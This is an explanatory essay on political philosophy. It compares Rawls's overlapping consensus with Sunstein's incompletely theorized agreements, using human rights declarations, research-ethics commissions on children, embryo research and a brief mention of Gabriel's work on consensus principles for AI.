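Rawls's overlapping consensus is agreement on basic principles of justice among people who accept them for different reasons. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, gives the example of one person who supports a conception of justice on religious grounds and another who derives it from Kant's or Mill's moral theory. Rawls distinguished this from a truce that each side would break if it became strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, both sides think the principles are right, so they can be expected to keep to them even if the balance of power changes.

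Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that judges often settle cases through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on who should win and on a fairly narrow reason, but not on a general theory. Similarly, people can pass a law protecting endangered species without agreeing on why. They may value nature for its own sake, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine.

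One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to make each punishment fit the crime, but the members disagreed about how to rank crimes by seriousness. Others wanted punishments that would deter crime, but there was no evidence on how small changes in a sentence affect crime. The members gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

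Sunstein says that Rawls mainly wanted to know how people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles, whereas he himself mainly wants to know how people can agree on particular cases when they disagree about principles. By this distinction, the declaration is closer to Rawls's kind of agreement, because the delegates accepted general rights and left many applications open. The National Commission's advice on children is closer to Sunstein's, although Benjamin describes the commission's agreement as a type of overlapping consensus. The Belmont principles fall somewhere in between, because people can accept them while disagreeing about both the theory behind them and what they require in a given study.

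Sunstein sees several advantages in leaving theory out. Judges have little time, and they can show respect for each other by not attacking convictions that the case doesn't require them to discuss. The losing side also loses less: "They lose a decision, but not the world." But he accepts that people can agree on something bad. If past sentences reflected prejudice, so would guidelines based on them. Likewise, the farmer and her neighbour could settle their argument by building whatever barn was usual in the district, even if hens were miserable in such barns.

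In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel proposes looking for a global overlapping consensus on the principles that AI systems should follow, with human rights as one possible basis. But he thinks it may be premature to speak of such a consensus, partly because people who agree that AI should be fair may mean different things by "fair".

### The same words with different meanings

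Human rights have this problem too. The political scientist Jack Donnelly holds that societies agree strongly on the concepts of human rights but vary more in how they understand and apply them. *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a critical response to Donnelly, describes his hope that this more modest claim would be easier to defend. It probably is, but the variation must have limits. Suppose a government accepts a right to take part in politics but allows only one party to stand for election. It may call this its own way of applying the right, while its critics call it a violation.

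Defenders of vague wording can reply that it still gives people something to appeal to. Hoover's *Rereading the UDHR* describes an approach that treats human rights as claims people use to challenge those in power, rather than as a finished code. On this view, citizens may later quote a declaration against a government that signed it for show. This is a good reason to want a shared text, but it doesn't mean that all the signatories agreed on what it required.

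### New cases

People who agree on familiar cases for different reasons may disagree when a new case comes up. Suppose that one commissioner thinks nobody may expose a child to serious risk for other people's benefit, and another thinks that a study is acceptable if its expected benefits to everyone outweigh the risks:

| Proposed study | First commissioner | Second commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh healthy children to make a growth chart | Allow | Allow |
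| Give a sick child a risky drug that is her best hope | Allow | Allow |
| Infect healthy children with a dangerous disease out of idle curiosity | Forbid | Forbid |
| Infect a few healthy children with a dangerous disease to find a vaccine that will save thousands | Forbid | Allow |

If they had discussed only the first three studies, they might have thought that they agreed about research on children.

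In the 1990s, researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore studied whether cheaper repairs to old houses would protect children from lead paint. They followed families with young children in houses that had received different levels of repair, and tested the children's blood for lead. A review board had approved the study, but when two families sued, Maryland's highest court compared it to the Tuskegee syphilis study. The court ruled in 2001 that parents could not consent to research that put their child at risk and was not meant to benefit the child.

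Defenders of the study answered that the houses were safer than most others the families could have rented, and that the results could help many other poor children. Both sides could cite the Belmont Report, since the court's concern fits respect for persons and the worry about using poor people as subjects, while the defenders could appeal to beneficence. Comparing cases didn't help either, because the two sides disagreed about whether Tuskegee was the right comparison.

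Abortion raises a similar difficulty for the declaration. Article 3 gives everyone a right to life. Someone who believes that God gives each human being this right may extend it to a fetus, while someone who bases it on a person's interest in her own future may not. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a later treaty based partly on the declaration, concluded that the right to life requires countries to allow abortion when a pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health. Angelus News, a Catholic outlet, described this position as a threat to the longstanding consensus.

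This fits Sunstein's account, since one of his examples is that people agree murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. He and Maritain could add that people on both sides of that debate condemn slavery and torture. Similarly, a review board can reject a study like Tuskegee without deciding who was right about the houses in Baltimore. Agreement on part of a subject can be useful, provided that people don't assume it covers the rest.

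### Consensus and bargaining

Benjamin distinguishes consensus, in which everyone thinks the conclusion is right, from compromise, in which each side still thinks the policy is at least partly wrong but prefers it to having no agreement. His example is the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on embryo research. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, and others thought research on embryos could do a great deal of good. The majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, which anyone who regards a 13-day-old embryo as a person has to see as a concession.

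Commissions have an incentive to make concessions because they usually have no power except persuasion. Morris Abram, who chaired a later US commission on medical ethics, and the attorney Susan Wolf argued that such a body must be nearly unanimous to have any effect. When Abram's commission reported on access to health care, its members avoided speaking of a right to health care and referred instead to society's obligation to provide access. Benjamin cites three critics of this compromise. Ronald Bayer thought it deprived people with poor health care of the strongest language for demanding more, and John Arras made a similar criticism. Baruch Brody thought the commission should have set out the rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose.

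The National Commission also had to persuade Congress and the public, so its near-unanimity may owe something to the same pressure. Toulmin recalled that the members were surer of their verdicts than of their principles, which suggests they were not just bargaining, but he was hardly a neutral witness, since he used the story to support his own theory. For some delegates, leaving God out of Article 1 of the declaration was clearly a concession. Church Life Journal's *Maritain's Postwar Compromise of Natural Law* credits Moyn with showing that the wider postwar settlement was conservative and owed much to fear of both communism and liberalism. If so, some of its supporters might lose interest once those fears faded.

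Benjamin replies that agreement can add moral weight to a recommendation when a group's members are well informed, conscientious and free to dissent, and hold a range of reasonable views. This is plausible if people reason separately from different premises and reach the same verdict, because a mistake in one premise need not affect the others. But if they were all confident of the verdict first and then each found a justification in their own tradition, the variety of justifications adds little. Toulmin's description of the commission seems closer to the second case. Its members may well have been right about research on five-year-olds, but the best evidence for that is how clear the cases seemed to them rather than how many philosophies they could cite.

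The question that Maritain's colleagues avoided still comes up. Religion & Liberty's *Natural, Thus Universal, Human Rights* describes a US Senate hearing in September 2025 on the nomination of Riley Barnes to a State Department post responsible for human rights. Barnes said that rights come from God, not governments, and Senator Tim Kaine called this "very, very troubling". The two could presumably have agreed on a long list of rights, but the source of those rights matters when someone wants to change the list. A legislature can repeal rights that come from the law but not rights that come from God, though people would still have to decide whose account of God's wishes to accept.
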